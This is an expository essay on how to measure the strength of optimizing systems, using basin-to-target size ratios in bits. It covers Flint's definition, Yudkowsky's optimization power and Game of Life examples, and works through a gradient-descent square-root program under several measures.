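# Measuring how strongly a system optimizes: basin size, target size, tolerated perturbations and speed

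## Optimizing systems and the proposals to measure them

In mathematics, optimization means finding the input at which a function takes its smallest or largest value. The function is called the objective function, and the set of allowed inputs is called the feasible region. Engineers use the word more loosely, to mean improving a thing until it serves its purpose. For example, the managers of a nail factory optimize it by making more nails for the same money. In both uses, the person optimizing is separate from the thing being optimized.

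A third use of the term is newer and broader. A tree that loses branches in a storm keeps growing towards its full size, and a building crew that finds a wall missing in the morning rebuilds it. Each of these systems ends up in one of relatively few arrangements of its matter, out of an enormous number of possible ones, and can get there by many routes. Since 2008, a small circle of writers, mostly on the web forum LessWrong, has tried to describe what such systems have in common and measure it. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) suggests that optimization may have a common scale, as information does in the bit, which proved useful in very different settings. Optimization still has no accepted formal definition, as the research group Dovetail acknowledges in *Defining optimization*, and people in the field tend to feel that they know it when they see it.

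### A ball in a valley

A ball rolling in a valley can illustrate nearly all the terms. Suppose the valley is a groove with one low point, and the ball can only move forwards and back along it. The ball's position along the groove and its velocity describe it at any instant. Each pair of these numbers is a state, and the set of all possible pairs is the state space, here a plane with position on one axis and velocity on the other. As the ball rolls, its state traces a curve through the plane, called its trajectory. A dynamical system consists of a state and a rule by which the present state determines later ones. For the ball, the rule comes from gravity, the slope of the ground and friction.

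Friction drains the ball's energy, so it swings back and forth in shrinking arcs and settles at the bottom. The state "at the bottom, not moving" is an attractor because the system moves towards it from a wide range of starting states and stays near it after a slight disturbance. An attractor can also contain many states, as when a system settles into a repeating loop. The starting states from which the ball ends up in the attractor form the basin of attraction, or basin.

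The valley is a stretch of ground, while the basin is a region of the position-velocity plane, so whether a ball is in the basin depends on its speed as well as its position. A ball released at rest anywhere between the two rims is in the basin, but one at the very bottom may be outside it if it is moving fast enough. Ignoring friction and spin, a ball moving faster than about 4.4 metres per second at the bottom escapes over a rim one metre high.

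The target set consists of the states that count as having arrived. It usually needs a tolerance. If friction weakens as the ball slows, the ball gets ever closer to rest without reaching it, so an observer has to set a threshold, such as being within a centimetre of the bottom and moving slower than a centimetre per second. A perturbation is a change that comes from outside the rule governing how the state changes. Pushing the ball alters its state, while digging a ditch across the slope alters the rule.

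### Flint's definition

*The ground of optimization* (Alex Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move into a target set from any state in a larger basin, and that keeps tending towards the same target set despite perturbations. By this definition, a ball in a valley is an optimizing system.

Billiard balls moving on a table are not an optimizing system. They come to rest, but if a player shifts one while they are still moving, they will come to rest somewhere else, because they don't tend toward any particular arrangement. A satellite fails to qualify for a different reason. A nudge puts it into a slightly different orbit, and it stays there instead of returning to the old one.

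Flint applies the definition to whole systems. He puts the ball, the valley and anything else that matters into one state space, rather than first picking out an optimizer and then asking what it does to its surroundings. In many cases he thinks there is no optimizer to pick out, and that asking which part of a growing tree does the optimizing is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. This makes optimization a much weaker notion than agency, which others have accepted deliberately. The draft *Introduction to optimization* (2023) also counts balls rolling into basins as optimization and treats agents as a special case, to be understood later.

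The definition runs into trouble over unlimited time, because any sealed system eventually runs down. Its power source empties, its materials decay, and only a uniform gas remains, so no sealed tree or building crew would stay at its target forever. Flint offers two repairs, which are to assume an outside power supply or to ask only whether the system tends towards its target up to some stated time. He does not think the problem is serious, since people call a thermostat a temperature regulator even though it will eventually decay.

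A reviewer of the essay objected that the clause about perturbations is redundant, because a ball that is still inside the basin after a push will, by definition, reach the target. This is correct for pushes. But if the state space records only the ball's position and velocity, digging a ditch changes the basin itself, and knowing the old basin is not enough to tell whether the ball will still arrive. Enlarging the state space to include the shape of the ground would restore the reviewer's point, and Flint does say that his system includes the physical valley. However, the basin would then have to cover every shape the ground might take, and hardly anyone could write it down. In practice, the perturbation clause is not redundant, and how much it adds depends on what the state space leaves out.

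The same reviewer observed that the definition is close to the textbook notion of an attractor, and Flint says so too. This similarity helps with measurement, since the study of dynamical systems already has methods for analyzing basins, disturbances and rates of approach.

### Why anyone wants a number

So far the definition sorts systems into two classes. Flint thinks the difference is one of degree, and he argues for this by adding a robot to the valley.

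The robot has the goal of getting the ball to the bottom. The target set is the same as before, and so, in Flint's description, is the set of places where the ball may start, but the system now tolerates more kinds of perturbation. The ball alone tolerates changes to its position and velocity but little else. It would stop rolling if it were turned into a cube, and a barrier across the slope would leave it stuck. A sufficiently intelligent robot would lift the ball over the barrier and cope with many other kinds of obstacle. Flint sees a continuous series of systems between these two, each tolerating a wider set of perturbations than the last, and describes them as running from weak to strong optimization.

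Flint points out that the robot also adds weaknesses. Cutting a wire or flipping one bit in its memory may stop it, and a flipped bit may instead reverse a sign in its program so that it carries the ball to the highest point of the valley. Few microscopic changes would keep a bare ball from rolling down, but a great many would wreck a computer. So "more robust" here means that the system survives more kinds of disturbance, even though it may be easier to break in some respects. A claim about degrees of optimization is hard to check until someone specifies which disturbances count and how to add them up.

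### Who proposed what

Flint's essay contains a list of three ways to "quantify optimizing systems", and neither the size of the basin nor speed is on it.

The first is robustness, which he divides into the number of dimensions along which one can perturb the system without destroying its tendency towards the target, and the size of the perturbation it can absorb along each. His example is a self-driving car, which will still find its way across the city if someone moves it to a different place on the road, but probably won't if someone changes the memory that holds its driving program.

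The other two concern how the system is built. Duality is how far the system can be divided into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized. A robot moving a vase can be divided cleanly this way, but a tree hardly can. A system is retargetable if a microscopic change can give it a different target set while leaving it an optimizing system. Changing a few of the robot's memory cells will make it put the vase somewhere else. No comparably small change will make a ball settle halfway up a hillside. A tree lies between the two, since a gardener who wanted leaves of another shape would have to alter the genetic code in all its cells at once. Flint gives no formula for either property, and neither directly indicates how strongly a system tends toward its current target.

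In the essay, a system counts as an optimizing system only if its target set is small relative to its basin. Flint turned this condition into a measure in the comments. A commenter had asked him to consider a box with a rock in it, in an otherwise empty universe. Nothing happens there, even in response to someone moving the rock out of the box. Flint answered that one can count every state as a target state, but then the target set and the basin are the same size and the degree of optimization is zero. In general, he wrote, the degree of optimization can be measured by the size of the target set relative to that of the basin.

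It is convenient to turn the fraction over, so that more optimization gives a larger number:

size ratio = size of the basin ÷ size of the target set

For the rock, the ratio of basin size to target set size is 1. Taking the logarithm to base 2 expresses this ratio in bits and gives Flint's zero, since log₂ 1 = 0. A system whose basin is eight times the size of its target set scores 3 bits.

Rohin Shah, an AI researcher, proposed measuring speed in another comment on the essay. He defined a task as an environment with a target set, and said that an object solves the task if adding it to the environment produces an optimizing system for that target. He then graded the object's performance by how quickly the system reaches the target and how robust the process is to perturbations. In his reply, Flint also named speed and robustness of convergence as things an added object might change.

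In his newsletter summary of the essay, Shah graded systems by their robustness and by how small their target set is. The second measure resembles Flint's ratio but leaves out the basin, so the two can give very different results. A pebble wedged in a crack has a tiny target set and a basin no larger, so it scores very well on smallness but gets zero bits on the ratio.

### Yudkowsky's bits

The logarithm has an older source. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and its dangers, proposed a measure of optimization twelve years before Flint's essay, first in *Optimization* (2008) and then at more length in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It requires a set of possible outcomes and a preference ordering, which ranks them from best to worst. Take the outcome that actually came about, count the outcomes at least as good as that one (itself included), and divide by the number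 of all outcomes. The optimization power is minus the base-2 logarithm of this share:

optimization power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as the actual one ÷ all outcomes)

Suppose there are eight possible outcomes and the process achieves the second best. Two of the eight are at least that good, which is a share of one quarter, so the score is 2 bits. The best outcome would have scored 3 bits, the fourth best 1 bit and the worst 0. Each further bit halves the share, so a score of 20 bits means that only about one in a million outcomes is at least as good as the one achieved. The score depends only on rank, so making the best outcome a thousand times more valuable would not change any score.

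Counting treats all outcomes as equally likely, which they often are not. Yudkowsky therefore allows the count to be replaced with a measure, a rule that assigns a size to each set of outcomes, and he interprets that size as the set's probability in the absence of optimization. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* calls these probabilities a "default distribution" and interprets them as beliefs about what happens if nobody acts, or if someone takes a default action. Researchers disagree about where such a distribution should come from.

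Yudkowsky also wanted to use the number as evidence of an optimizer, since an outcome that would be very surprising without one suggests that there was one. A commenter on the post objected that this does not follow from the bits alone. If we know that any optimizer present would achieve at least 100 bits, then an outcome of 10 bits is evidence against an optimizer, even though chance would do as well only once in 1,024 tries. The objection seems right, because evidence depends on how probable the outcome is both with and without an optimizer, and Yudkowsky's number uses only the probability without one. The number can still measure how rare a result is.

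Another commenter compared two searches for high ground, one on a landscape with a single hill and the other among many hills. If the landscapes are equally large and the peaks equally rare, both searches score the same number of bits, even though finding the highest of many peaks seems harder. Yudkowsky replied that he was only adding up the measure of a set, and that how hard a landscape is to search depends on the searcher. His measure therefore leaves out, by design, the route a search takes to the peak.

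Flint draws a similar contrast. He writes that he distinguishes optimization from its absence mainly by robustness, whereas Yudkowsky looks at the improbability of the final configuration. These criteria can give very different results. Suppose a blindfolded man throws a pebble and it happens to land in a cup. If he wanted it to land there, the throw scores many bits on Yudkowsky's measure, but the result isn't robust, because a nudge to his arm would have sent the pebble elsewhere. By contrast, a marble dropped on a slightly tilted tray ends up in the lower half wherever it starts and however often someone flicks it back up. This outcome is robust but worth only 1 bit, because the target is half the tray.

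Even when both measures use bits, they compare the target set with different sets. Suppose a state space has 64 equally large cells, with a basin of 16 cells and a target set of 2. Flint's comparison uses the basin, which gives log₂ (16 ÷ 2) = 3 bits. Yudkowsky's uses the whole space, regardless of how much of it the system can reach the target from. If the two target cells are the outcomes at least as good as the actual one, his measure gives log₂ (64 ÷ 2) = 5 bits.

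Some commenters urged Flint to adopt a preference ordering too, because it would cover a traveller who wants to go as fast as possible. This traveller has no target set, since at any speed he would rather go faster. Flint accepted the example but worried that, if the ordering can be chosen freely, every system moves up some ordering. The draft *Introduction to optimization* has the same problem, since one can declare whatever path a system followed to be the ordering. A target set can also be chosen to fit what a system does, as the rock in the box shows, but in that case one can at least detect it from the size ratio.

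Dovetail's later *Optimization* includes among its measures of strength bits, robustness, retargetability, how far up an ordering a system climbs, and how long it keeps climbing. It also notes that the terminology has not settled. For example, Yudkowsky uses "optimization power" for an amount, measured in bits, while Dovetail uses it for optimization per unit of time, by analogy with power in physics.

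### The order of measurement

The order in which to measure the quantities largely follows from how they depend on one another. The target comes first, because the basin is the set of states that lead to it, and a looser tolerance can change both. The next step is to choose a measure, such as counting, length, volume or probability, and use it to find the sizes of the two sets. Perturbations follow, since whether a push keeps the system from reaching the target depends on where the edge of the basin lies. Then one can time the convergence, but only for trajectories that arrive. Comparison between systems comes last, and the ranking may depend on the quantity used. For example, ranking the ball with the robot and the ball without it by the obstacles they overcome may give the opposite order from ranking them by the smallest change that stops them.

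## Fixing the target and comparing its size with the basin's

Calculating the size ratio takes a single division, but several things must be specified first, including the system's variables, their ranges and the target. These aren't given in advance for a tree or a building crew, but they can be for a mathematical model. *Optimizing the stable behavior of parameter-dependent dynamical systems* (2011), a paper on tuning a system so that more starting states lead to its target, includes an example with two variables that each range from −1 to 1. The target is the square where both variables lie between −0.05 and 0.05. The state space has an area of 4 and the target an area of 0.01, so the basin can be at most 400 times the size of the target. This caps the score at 8.6 bits, regardless of how the system moves.

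### Which variables count as the state

Flint wants the state to cover the whole physical system. One example in *The ground of optimization* is a computer running gradient descent, a method that searches for the lowest value of a function by repeatedly taking a small step downhill. Flint takes the state to be the arrangement of all the computer's atoms, rather than just the current estimate. The target set then consists of every arrangement in which the memory holds the right answer, and the basin consists of every arrangement that amounts to a working computer running the algorithm. He considers it essential to include the whole system, because otherwise one ends up studying an inert part while something outside it does the optimizing.

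His choice also helps with an objection from the comments. Some programs find a minimum directly, by solving an equation, rather than by gradually improving a rough estimate. If the state is only the estimate, such a program follows no path to its target. Another reader replied that the computer as a whole does follow a path, from the loaded program to the finished answer.

But nobody can list the atomic arrangements of a working computer, let alone compare the sizes of two sets of them. Flint himself uses a far smaller state space for a program that computes the square root of two, where the starting states are the possible values of one variable. This assumes that everything left out keeps working.

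The choice of variables also matters for a physical reason. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky imagines a switch in an unknown position and an operation that forces it to 1, which reduces two possible states to one and so counts as 1 bit. The second law of thermodynamics requires the operation to pass 1 bit of disorder to something else, such as a photon of waste heat, which Yudkowsky ignores because nobody cares about it. If the state includes the photon, the two starting states lead to two different end states, and the narrowing remains only if neither the target nor the measure depends on the photon.

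Extra variables can also inflate the score. A commenter on Flint's essay pointed out that one can add any number of dummy variables to a system and have the rules reset them to zero at every step. Each addition enlarges the basin but not the target. For example, a program that overwrites an 8-bit variable with 0 takes 256 possible states to one and scores 8 bits. With a 64-bit variable it scores 64 bits, though the job is no harder. The commenter suggested choosing the simplest adequate state space, but expected the result to still depend on the observer's prior assumptions. The problem is smaller when two systems share a state space, because dummy variables that both systems reset raise both scores by the same amount.

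The example also shows that a high score isn't necessarily impressive. *Defining optimization* accepts that most definitions will count very simple attractors as optimization, even though people are interested in optimization because it seems surprising or unusual.

### Tolerance and time limit

The textbook definition of a basin includes no tolerance or deadline. *Topological properties of basins of attraction* (2020), for instance, defines the basin of a point as all the states from which the system approaches that point as the number of steps goes to infinity. This definition suits proofs better than measurement, because nobody can observe infinitely many steps and a single point on a line has zero length. The ratio of the basin's length to the target's would therefore be infinite for every system whose basin has any length.

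The same difficulty with Yudkowsky's measure came up in a discussion under the draft *Introduction to optimization*. Suppose the outcomes are the numbers from 0 to 1, all equally likely by default, and lower is better. Every outcome then gets a finite score except 0, which gets infinitely many bits.

A tolerance solves this by giving the target some width, but the score then depends on that width. If the system converges to its target point from everywhere in the basin, a tighter tolerance shrinks the target without changing the basin. Halving the tolerance then adds 1 bit to the score on a line, while halving it in every direction adds 10 bits in a ten-dimensional state space. A score is therefore nearly meaningless without its tolerance, which should come from outside the calculation, for example from the precision a carpenter needs.

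A time limit affects the basin instead, by excluding starts from which the system would reach the target too late. Flint suggested a limit because sealed systems eventually decay, but it matters even for systems that never wear out. It also clears up an ambiguity that one reader noticed in his definition, which requires a system to tend towards its target. A system could do that without ever reaching it. With a tolerance and a deadline, a start belongs to the basin if the system comes within the tolerance before the deadline.

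### Reached once or kept

If the target specifies only a position, a ball that crosses the bottom of the valley at 5 metres per second has reached the target, even though it is about to leave over the far rim.

Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar define both ways of arriving in *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (2021). The Game of Life is an infinite grid of cells, each alive or dead, which all change at once. A live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three comes alive, and every other cell is dead at the next step. Krakovna and Kumar call a state of the whole grid a pattern and a set of patterns a property. If s(n) is the pattern after n steps and P is a property, then:

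- the run achieves P if s(n) is in P for some n
- the run fixes P if s(n) is in P for every n above some bound

Achieving a property is much easier. For any pattern, however fragile, let P be the set of all grids that contain it at the start. Every run achieves this property at step zero, even if the pattern falls apart at step one.

The two definitions agree when P is stable, meaning that a grid in P never leaves P. Krakovna and Kumar note that one can make any property stable by adding all the states that follow from its members, but this enlarges the target, sometimes absurdly. For the ball, it would add every position that a fast ball passes through after crossing the bottom, including those beyond the rim. Adding a speed limit to the target instead would change it much less.

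Nobody can check that a system stays put forever. *Approximate Topological Optimization using Multi-Mode Estimation for Robot Motion Planning* (2021) deals with programs that improve a robot's path step by step. Because a single small step can look like convergence, the paper suggests counting a path as converged only after the program has stayed within the tolerance for a set number of steps. A program that stalls for longer than that will still be counted as converged.

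Krakovna and Kumar define robustness in terms of achievement. They place the finite pattern under study, p, into surroundings called a context. The pattern is robust for P within a set of contexts C if the run achieves P from every context in C. Its basin is the largest set of contexts for which this holds. This basin is a set of surroundings, whereas Flint's is a set of states of the whole system.

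Their main example is the eater, a small pattern that can destroy a glider (five live cells that crawl diagonally across the grid) and then recover its own shape. If the target is a grid containing only the eater, the basin includes contexts in which gliders approach along the right line. Even for a small pattern in a world with simple rules, the basin is easy to get wrong. An early version of the post said these glider contexts were the entire basin, but a reader objected that many other patterns die out by themselves and also leave the eater alone on the grid. The post now says only that the basin contains the glider contexts.

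Another approach is to fix the contexts and look for the smallest property that the pattern achieves in all of them, which Krakovna and Kumar call the minimal property. For an eater facing gliders, this property has one member, the grid containing only the eater. For a still life (a pattern that never changes) surrounded by other still lifes, each context produces a different final grid, so the minimal property needs one member per context. With 100 contexts, the eater takes 100 starting states to 1 end state, which is 6.6 bits of optimization, while the still life takes 100 to 100, which is 0 bits. Using the minimal property makes it harder to pick a target that exaggerates how strongly the system optimizes, but someone still has to choose the contexts and decide what "smallest" means, which Krakovna and Kumar leave open.

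### From sizes to bits

S is the state space, B is the basin, T is the target set, and |B| and |T| are the sizes of B and T under the chosen measure. The score in bits is log₂(|B| ÷ |T|).

The basin must include the target, since a system that starts at its target has already arrived. The ratio of basin size to target size is therefore at least 1, and the score is at least zero. If the system has to stay in the target, T should first exclude any states the system will soon leave, such as the ball crossing the bottom at 5 metres per second.

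A commenter wondered whether a system would still count as optimizing if its target had only one state fewer than the whole space. The ratio makes this a matter of degree. If all 100 equally large states lead to a target set of 99, the score is log₂(100 ÷ 99), or about 0.014 bits.

Yudkowsky's measure, in the version that *Towards Measures of Optimisation* bases on a default distribution, gives the same number under two conditions. Suppose that there are only two ranks, with all the states in T tied for first place and all the others tied for last. If the system ends up in T, the outcomes at least as good are exactly the members of T. Suppose also that the default distribution is uniform on the basin, so that the probability of any part of the basin is its share of the basin's size. Then:

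−log₂(default probability of T) = −log₂(|T| ÷ |B|) = log₂(|B| ÷ |T|)

This default is like a system with its dynamics switched off, which stays wherever it is placed at random in the basin. The ratio compares how often that system would be in the target by chance with how often the system reaches the target when its dynamics are on, which is always. This is a fairly artificial idea of "no optimization", since a ball without gravity would still roll somewhere. A more realistic default would give a different number.

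If the default is uniform on the whole state space instead, Yudkowsky's score is log₂(|S| ÷ |T|), which splits into two parts:

log₂(|S| ÷ |T|) = log₂(|S| ÷ |B|) + log₂(|B| ÷ |T|)

With 64 equally large cells, a basin of 16 and a target of 2, the 5 bits split into 2 + 3. The 2 bits come from whatever put the system inside its basin, such as the person who set the ball down in the valley and not on the plain beyond it. Flint describes people using their agency to "tip the world into such a basin and then let go". The 3 bits come from what happens after they let go. If the basin doubles to 32 cells, the split becomes 1 + 4. The total is still 5 bits, so it can't be used to tell a system that finds its target from half of all states from one that needs careful placing.

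When nobody chooses the start, the whole-to-basin part measures luck. A start drawn evenly from the whole space lands in a given basin with probability |B| ÷ |S|, and this part contributes more bits when the basin is smaller. Its average over all random starts is the Shannon entropy of the basin sizes, which measures how unpredictable the resulting basin is. *When you can't count, sample! Computable entropies beyond equilibrium from basin volumes* (2022) proposes this entropy as a general description of systems with many attractors. For an ecosystem, for instance, it might indicate how many different stable communities a given mix of interactions allows. The entropy describes how the whole space divides into basins, but not how far the system narrows the possibilities within any of them.

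### The square-root program, worked through

Flint's program for finding the square root of two is simple enough to work out completely. It looks for the minimum of (x² − 2)², which is zero when x is √2 or −√2. The slope of this function is 4x(x² − 2), and at every step the program subtracts 0.001 times the slope from its current estimate:

new x = x − 0.004x(x² − 2)

It stops when the absolute value of the slope is less than 10⁻⁸. Flint starts it at 1.0, but writes that the initial estimate can be any number. He says the starting configurations include "each representable floating point number", meaning every number the computer's usual format can store.

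This is not so. Rearranging the rule makes it easier to see why:

new x = x × (1.008 − 0.004x²)

Each step multiplies the estimate by the factor in brackets. At x² = 2 the factor is exactly 1, so the estimate doesn't change. Between 0 and √2 the factor is slightly above 1, and the estimate rises slowly. Above √2 the factor is below 1, and the estimate shrinks. The factor reaches 0 at x² = 252, where x is about 15.87, and is negative beyond that, so the estimate changes sign. At x² = 502, where x is about 22.41, the factor is −1, and the estimate alternates between √502 and −√502. Any estimate further out grows in magnitude with every step. A start at 23 goes to −25.5, then to 40.5, then to −225, and in fewer than ten steps the numbers are too large for the computer to store.

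Starts between 15.87 and 22.41 can end up at either root. From 18, the next estimate is −5.18, and the program settles at −√2. From 21.5, the next estimate is −18.08, which is far enough from zero for the sign to change again. The estimate after that is 5.42, and the program settles at +√2. The outcomes for all positive starts are as follows.

| Starting estimate | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.00000000125 | stops at once, near 0 |
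| 0.00000000125 to 15.87 | +√2 |
| 15.87 to 21.00 | −√2 |
| 21.00 to 22.12 | +√2 |
| 22.12 to 22.41 | alternating bands, each about a fifth as wide as the last |
| above 22.41 | diverges |

For negative starts, the signs are reversed. The first row comes from the stopping rule. Close to 0 the slope is about −8x, so its size is below 10⁻⁸ when x is within 1.25 × 10⁻⁹ of 0. The program then stops immediately and returns a number near 0 as the square root of two. It also returns a number near 0 from starts in an interval about a billionth wide around 15.87, because one step from there lands next to 0, and from even narrower intervals at the other borders between bands. These intervals hardly affect the length of the basin. But the great majority of the numbers that a computer can store are either closer to 0 than 1.25 × 10⁻⁹ or further from it than 22.41, so Flint's description of the basin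 is wrong for most of the numbers it covers.

The length of the basin of +√2 can be found by symmetry, without adding up infinitely many bands. Apart from the slivers and the borders, every start between −√502 and √502 leads to one root or the other. Whenever x leads to +√2, −x leads to −√2, so the two basins are equally long. The interval is about 44.8 long, so each basin has a total length of about 22.4.

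With a tolerance of 0.01, the target runs from about 1.404 to 1.424 and is 0.02 long. The ratio of the basin's length to the target's is 22.4 ÷ 0.02, or about 1,120, which is 10.1 bits. Requiring the program to stay in the target, rather than just reach it, makes no difference here, because each step from inside this interval leads to another point inside it. Accepting −√2 as well would double both lengths and leave the ratio unchanged.

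The 10.1-bit score depends on measuring size by length and on the tolerance. The program's stopping rule is much stricter than that tolerance. Near √2, it stops only when the estimate is within about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the root. Using that distance as the tolerance raises the score to about 34 bits, although the program is the same.

A deadline can change the score just as much. From 1.0, the program needs roughly 260 steps to get within 0.01 of √2. If it has only 100 steps, Flint's starting point is no longer in the basin. The basin shrinks to the stretch from about 1.37 to 1.47, plus a few narrow strips further out from which the estimate jumps into that stretch. With 1,000 steps, the basin includes nearly all the original starting points, except those within about 0.004 of zero and in some similarly thin strips near the borders.

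The score does respond to a real change in the program. Replacing 0.001 with 0.01 would make the steps ten times as large, and the estimate would then diverge from any starting point beyond √52, or about 7.2. Each root's basin would shrink to a total length of 7.2, and the score at the original tolerance would fall from 10.1 to 8.5 bits.

If the state space is the interval from −√502 to √502, the whole-to-target score is 11.1 bits, made up of 1 bit for starting in the right one of two equal basins and 10.1 bits for the program's own work. If the estimate may start anywhere from −1,000 to 1,000, the total rises to 16.6 bits. The extra 5.5 bits all go to the whole-to-basin part, so the part for the program's own work stays at 10.1 bits.

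### Rocks, bottle caps and the universe

The rock in the box correctly scores zero, but the bottle cap is a harder case. Daniel Filan, an AI researcher, used it as a counterexample to definitions based only on how unusual the result is. A cap keeps water molecules inside a bottle, and far fewer arrangements have all the molecules inside than have them spread over the room, so the cap would seem to be an optimizer. Flint answers that the molecules stay in the bottle only if they start there. The basin and the target are therefore the same set, and the ratio of their sizes is 1.

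The split explains the disagreement. Suppose the bottle takes up a thousandth of a sealed room. Confining one molecule to the bottle counts as log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, so confining a million molecules counts as about 10 million bits on a measure that compares the target with the whole space. All of these bits are in the whole-to-basin part and are due to whoever filled the bottle. The basin-to-target part, the only part that could be due to the cap, is zero.

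A researcher at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory objected, in comments a colleague posted under the essay, that Flint had reached his verdict by choosing a convenient basin. She saw no reason to exclude arrangements with molecules outside the bottle. She then imagined a cap that lets water in but never out, so that every molecule in the room would eventually be in the bottle. This system optimizes if the basin includes those outside arrangements but not if the basin is Flint's, even though the molecules behave the same way in either case.

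Her argument works against a basin that someone chooses, but the basin should be discovered. It contains every state from which the system reaches the target, which matches Krakovna and Kumar's definition of it as the largest such set. For the one-way cap, the basin is the whole room, so using only the inside of the bottle would be a mistake. For an ordinary cap, declaring a larger basin does not make any molecules return to the bottle. She came close to this view when she suggested judging by the system's behaviour.

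The choice of target, by contrast, is a real one. A satellite has no tendency to return to its old orbit, but she pointed out that drag slowly brings it down, so if its target is "a scorched pile of junk" on the ground, it behaves like a ball in a valley. Both descriptions are correct. We can use the ratio to grade a target once someone has proposed it, but the satellite doesn't determine which target to grade.

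Flint and this critic also disagree about how strongly the universe optimizes. Matter and energy tend towards maximum entropy, a state in which everything has spread out evenly. Flint counts the possible arrangements of the universe and finds that nearly all of them are already close to this state. If all but one in a million were in the target set, the score would be about 0.0000014 bits, and the real fraction outside the target is far smaller than that. He concludes that the universe is at most an extremely weak optimizing system. She replies that a system that has moved nearly everything into its target should count as a strong optimizer.

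They seem to be judging different things. She is impressed by how much of the basin ends up in the target, but all of it does by definition, so by that standard the rock is a perfect optimizer too. The ratio measures how much larger the basin is than the target, and for the universe the two are almost the same size. Flint's verdict assumes that each microscopic arrangement counts equally, and it could change if sizes were assigned differently.

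### Infinite sets

*The ground of optimization* calls for a target that is small relative to the basin, but it is unclear what "small" means for infinite sets. *Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space* gives the example of an algorithm that takes any positive number and ends up close to a square root. The numbers close to the root can be paired one to one with all the positive numbers, so the target is as large as the basin in the sense in which mathematicians count infinite sets. The ratio of these sizes would wrongly imply that the algorithm did nothing.

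Using length instead of counting gives the neighbourhood of the root a finite size, but the set of positive numbers is still infinitely long. Repeatedly replacing x with the average of x and 2 ÷ x leads to √2 from every positive start, so the ratio of the basin's length to the target's is infinite whether the tolerance is 0.01 or 1. The score therefore no longer distinguishes between precise and sloppy work. Flint's program gets a finite score only because it fails for large numbers.

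The post suggests measuring size by probability, so that the whole state space has size 1 and no basin can be infinite. It also says that counting states can mislead even in a finite space. If the basin has more states than the attractor but is less probable, then moving from the basin to the attractor was likely to happen anyway and is no achievement. This can only occur if the basin leaves out the attractor, since a set is never less probable than a part of itself. When the target is inside the basin, the lowest possible score is zero. Counting can still mislead in that case, because a target that makes up most of the basin's probability scores less than 1 bit however few states it contains.

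Dynamical systems theory can describe infinite basins without first assigning probabilities. *Asymmetric coupling of nonchaotic Rulkov neurons* (2024) and *Final state sensitivity and fractal basin boundaries from coupled Chialvo neurons* (2025), both about mathematical models of nerve cells, use a scheme by Sprott and Xiong that measures distance from an attractor's centre in multiples of the attractor's size. The scheme then calculates what share of a ball of radius ξ around the centre lies in the basin. For large ξ, this share usually follows the rule P₀ ÷ ξ^γ, where P₀ and γ are constants fitted to the system.

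The exponent γ indicates the kind of basin. If γ is 0, the basin takes up a fixed share of the space however far out one looks, and if P₀ is also 1, it takes up practically all of it. If γ lies between 0 and n, the number of dimensions, the basin extends to infinity but thins out with distance. If γ equals n, the basin is finite, and the scheme gives it a relative size of P₀ to the power 1/n. P₀ is then the volume of the basin divided by that of a ball with the attractor's radius. Infinite basins have no such ratio, so the scheme reports how quickly they thin out, which allows some comparisons that calling them all infinite would not.

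### Goals without an end state

Some systems keep moving in one direction with no endpoint, like the traveller who always wants to go faster. Another example, from Flint's essay, is a person working to make money. Flint defines the target configurations as those with a high bank balance, and notes in passing that there is no upper bound, only a continuous gradient.

One could turn this into a target by setting a threshold, such as a million pounds, but the score would then depend on the threshold. Suppose there are 1,024 equally large levels of wealth, and a person always reaches the top quarter, wherever she starts. She scores 1 bit if the target is the top half and 2 bits if it is the top quarter. If the target is the top sixteenth, and she ends up there only when she starts there, the basin is no larger than the target and she scores zero. The highest score comes from the most demanding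 threshold that she reliably meets. Using that threshold is close to Yudkowsky's approach, in which the outcome sets the threshold.

With no upper limit on wealth, there is no top quarter until someone assigns a size to every level, so the difficulty with infinite sets returns. After discussing orderings with his commenters, Flint came to think that a version of his definition could use them. It would need a measure of how tightly the system's path narrows relative to its basin. He wanted this measure to be zero when all states are equally good, and very small when the ordering simply follows entropy, since nearly all states are then almost equally good. For the traveller, the measure could not depend on the size or shape of a peak, because there is no peak. He asked whether anyone knew of a suitable measure for the entropy case, but nobody in that exchange offered one.

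## Choosing how to assign sizes to sets of states

A size ratio depends on the measure as well as the system. The 10.1-bit score for Flint's square-root program comes from measuring sets of estimates by their length on the number line. The program doesn't require that choice, and other reasonable measures give scores several bits higher for the same code, basin and target.

### One program, four scores

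Suppose someone records the cube of the estimate instead of the estimate. People often make such switches. For example, one meteorologist may record the radius of raindrops and another their volume, which grows with the cube of the radius. The starting estimates that lead to either root lie between −√502 and √502, so their cubes lie between about −11,250 and 11,250, and each root's basin has half of that length. The target, from 1.404 to 1.424, becomes the interval from 2.769 to 2.889, which is 0.12 long. The ratio of basin length to target length is now about 93,700, or 16.5 bits.

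One could also count the numbers that the computer can store. The usual format, double precision, spaces its numbers unevenly. It has 2⁵² numbers between 1 and 2, as many between 2 and 4, and as many between a half and 1, and the pattern continues through more than a thousand halvings below 1. The basin of +√2 contains as many numbers as 1,027 of these intervals, while the target contains a fiftieth as many as one interval. The ratio of basin to target is about 51,400, or 15.6 bits.

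That figure includes starts so close to zero that the program's stopping rule halts it at once. Excluding them leaves only 34 stretches' worth of numbers in the basin and lowers the score to 10.7 bits. This removes about 97 percent of the numbers in the basin, but less than a ten-billionth of its length.

| How to measure size | Basin ÷ target | Score |
|---|---|---|
| length in x | 1,120 | 10.1 bits |
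| length in x³ | 93,700 | 16.5 bits |
| count of double-precision numbers, ignoring the stopping rule | 51,400 | 15.6 bits |
| count of double-precision numbers, with the stopping rule | 1,700 | 10.7 bits |

The scores differ because a measure can give some parts of the state space more weight than others. Let w(x) be the weight per unit of length at x, so that the size of a set is the integral of w over it. Then, for a basin B and a target T:

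score = log₂(length of B ÷ length of T) + log₂(average w over B ÷ average w over T)

If w is constant, the last term is zero, so switching from centimetres to inches does not change the result. Measuring length in a new variable y = g(x) is the same as setting w(x) = |g′(x)|, the rate at which y changes with x. For y = x³, w(x) = 3x², which averages 502 over the basin and 6 over the target. The last term is then log₂(502 ÷ 6), or 6.4 bits, which is the difference between 10.1 and 16.5.

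This gap can be arbitrarily large. A measure that puts half of the basin's weight on the target gives 1 bit, and one that puts a millionth of it there gives about 20 bits. But a system whose basin and target are the same set, such as the rock or the capped bottle, scores zero under every measure, because the two sets always have the same size.

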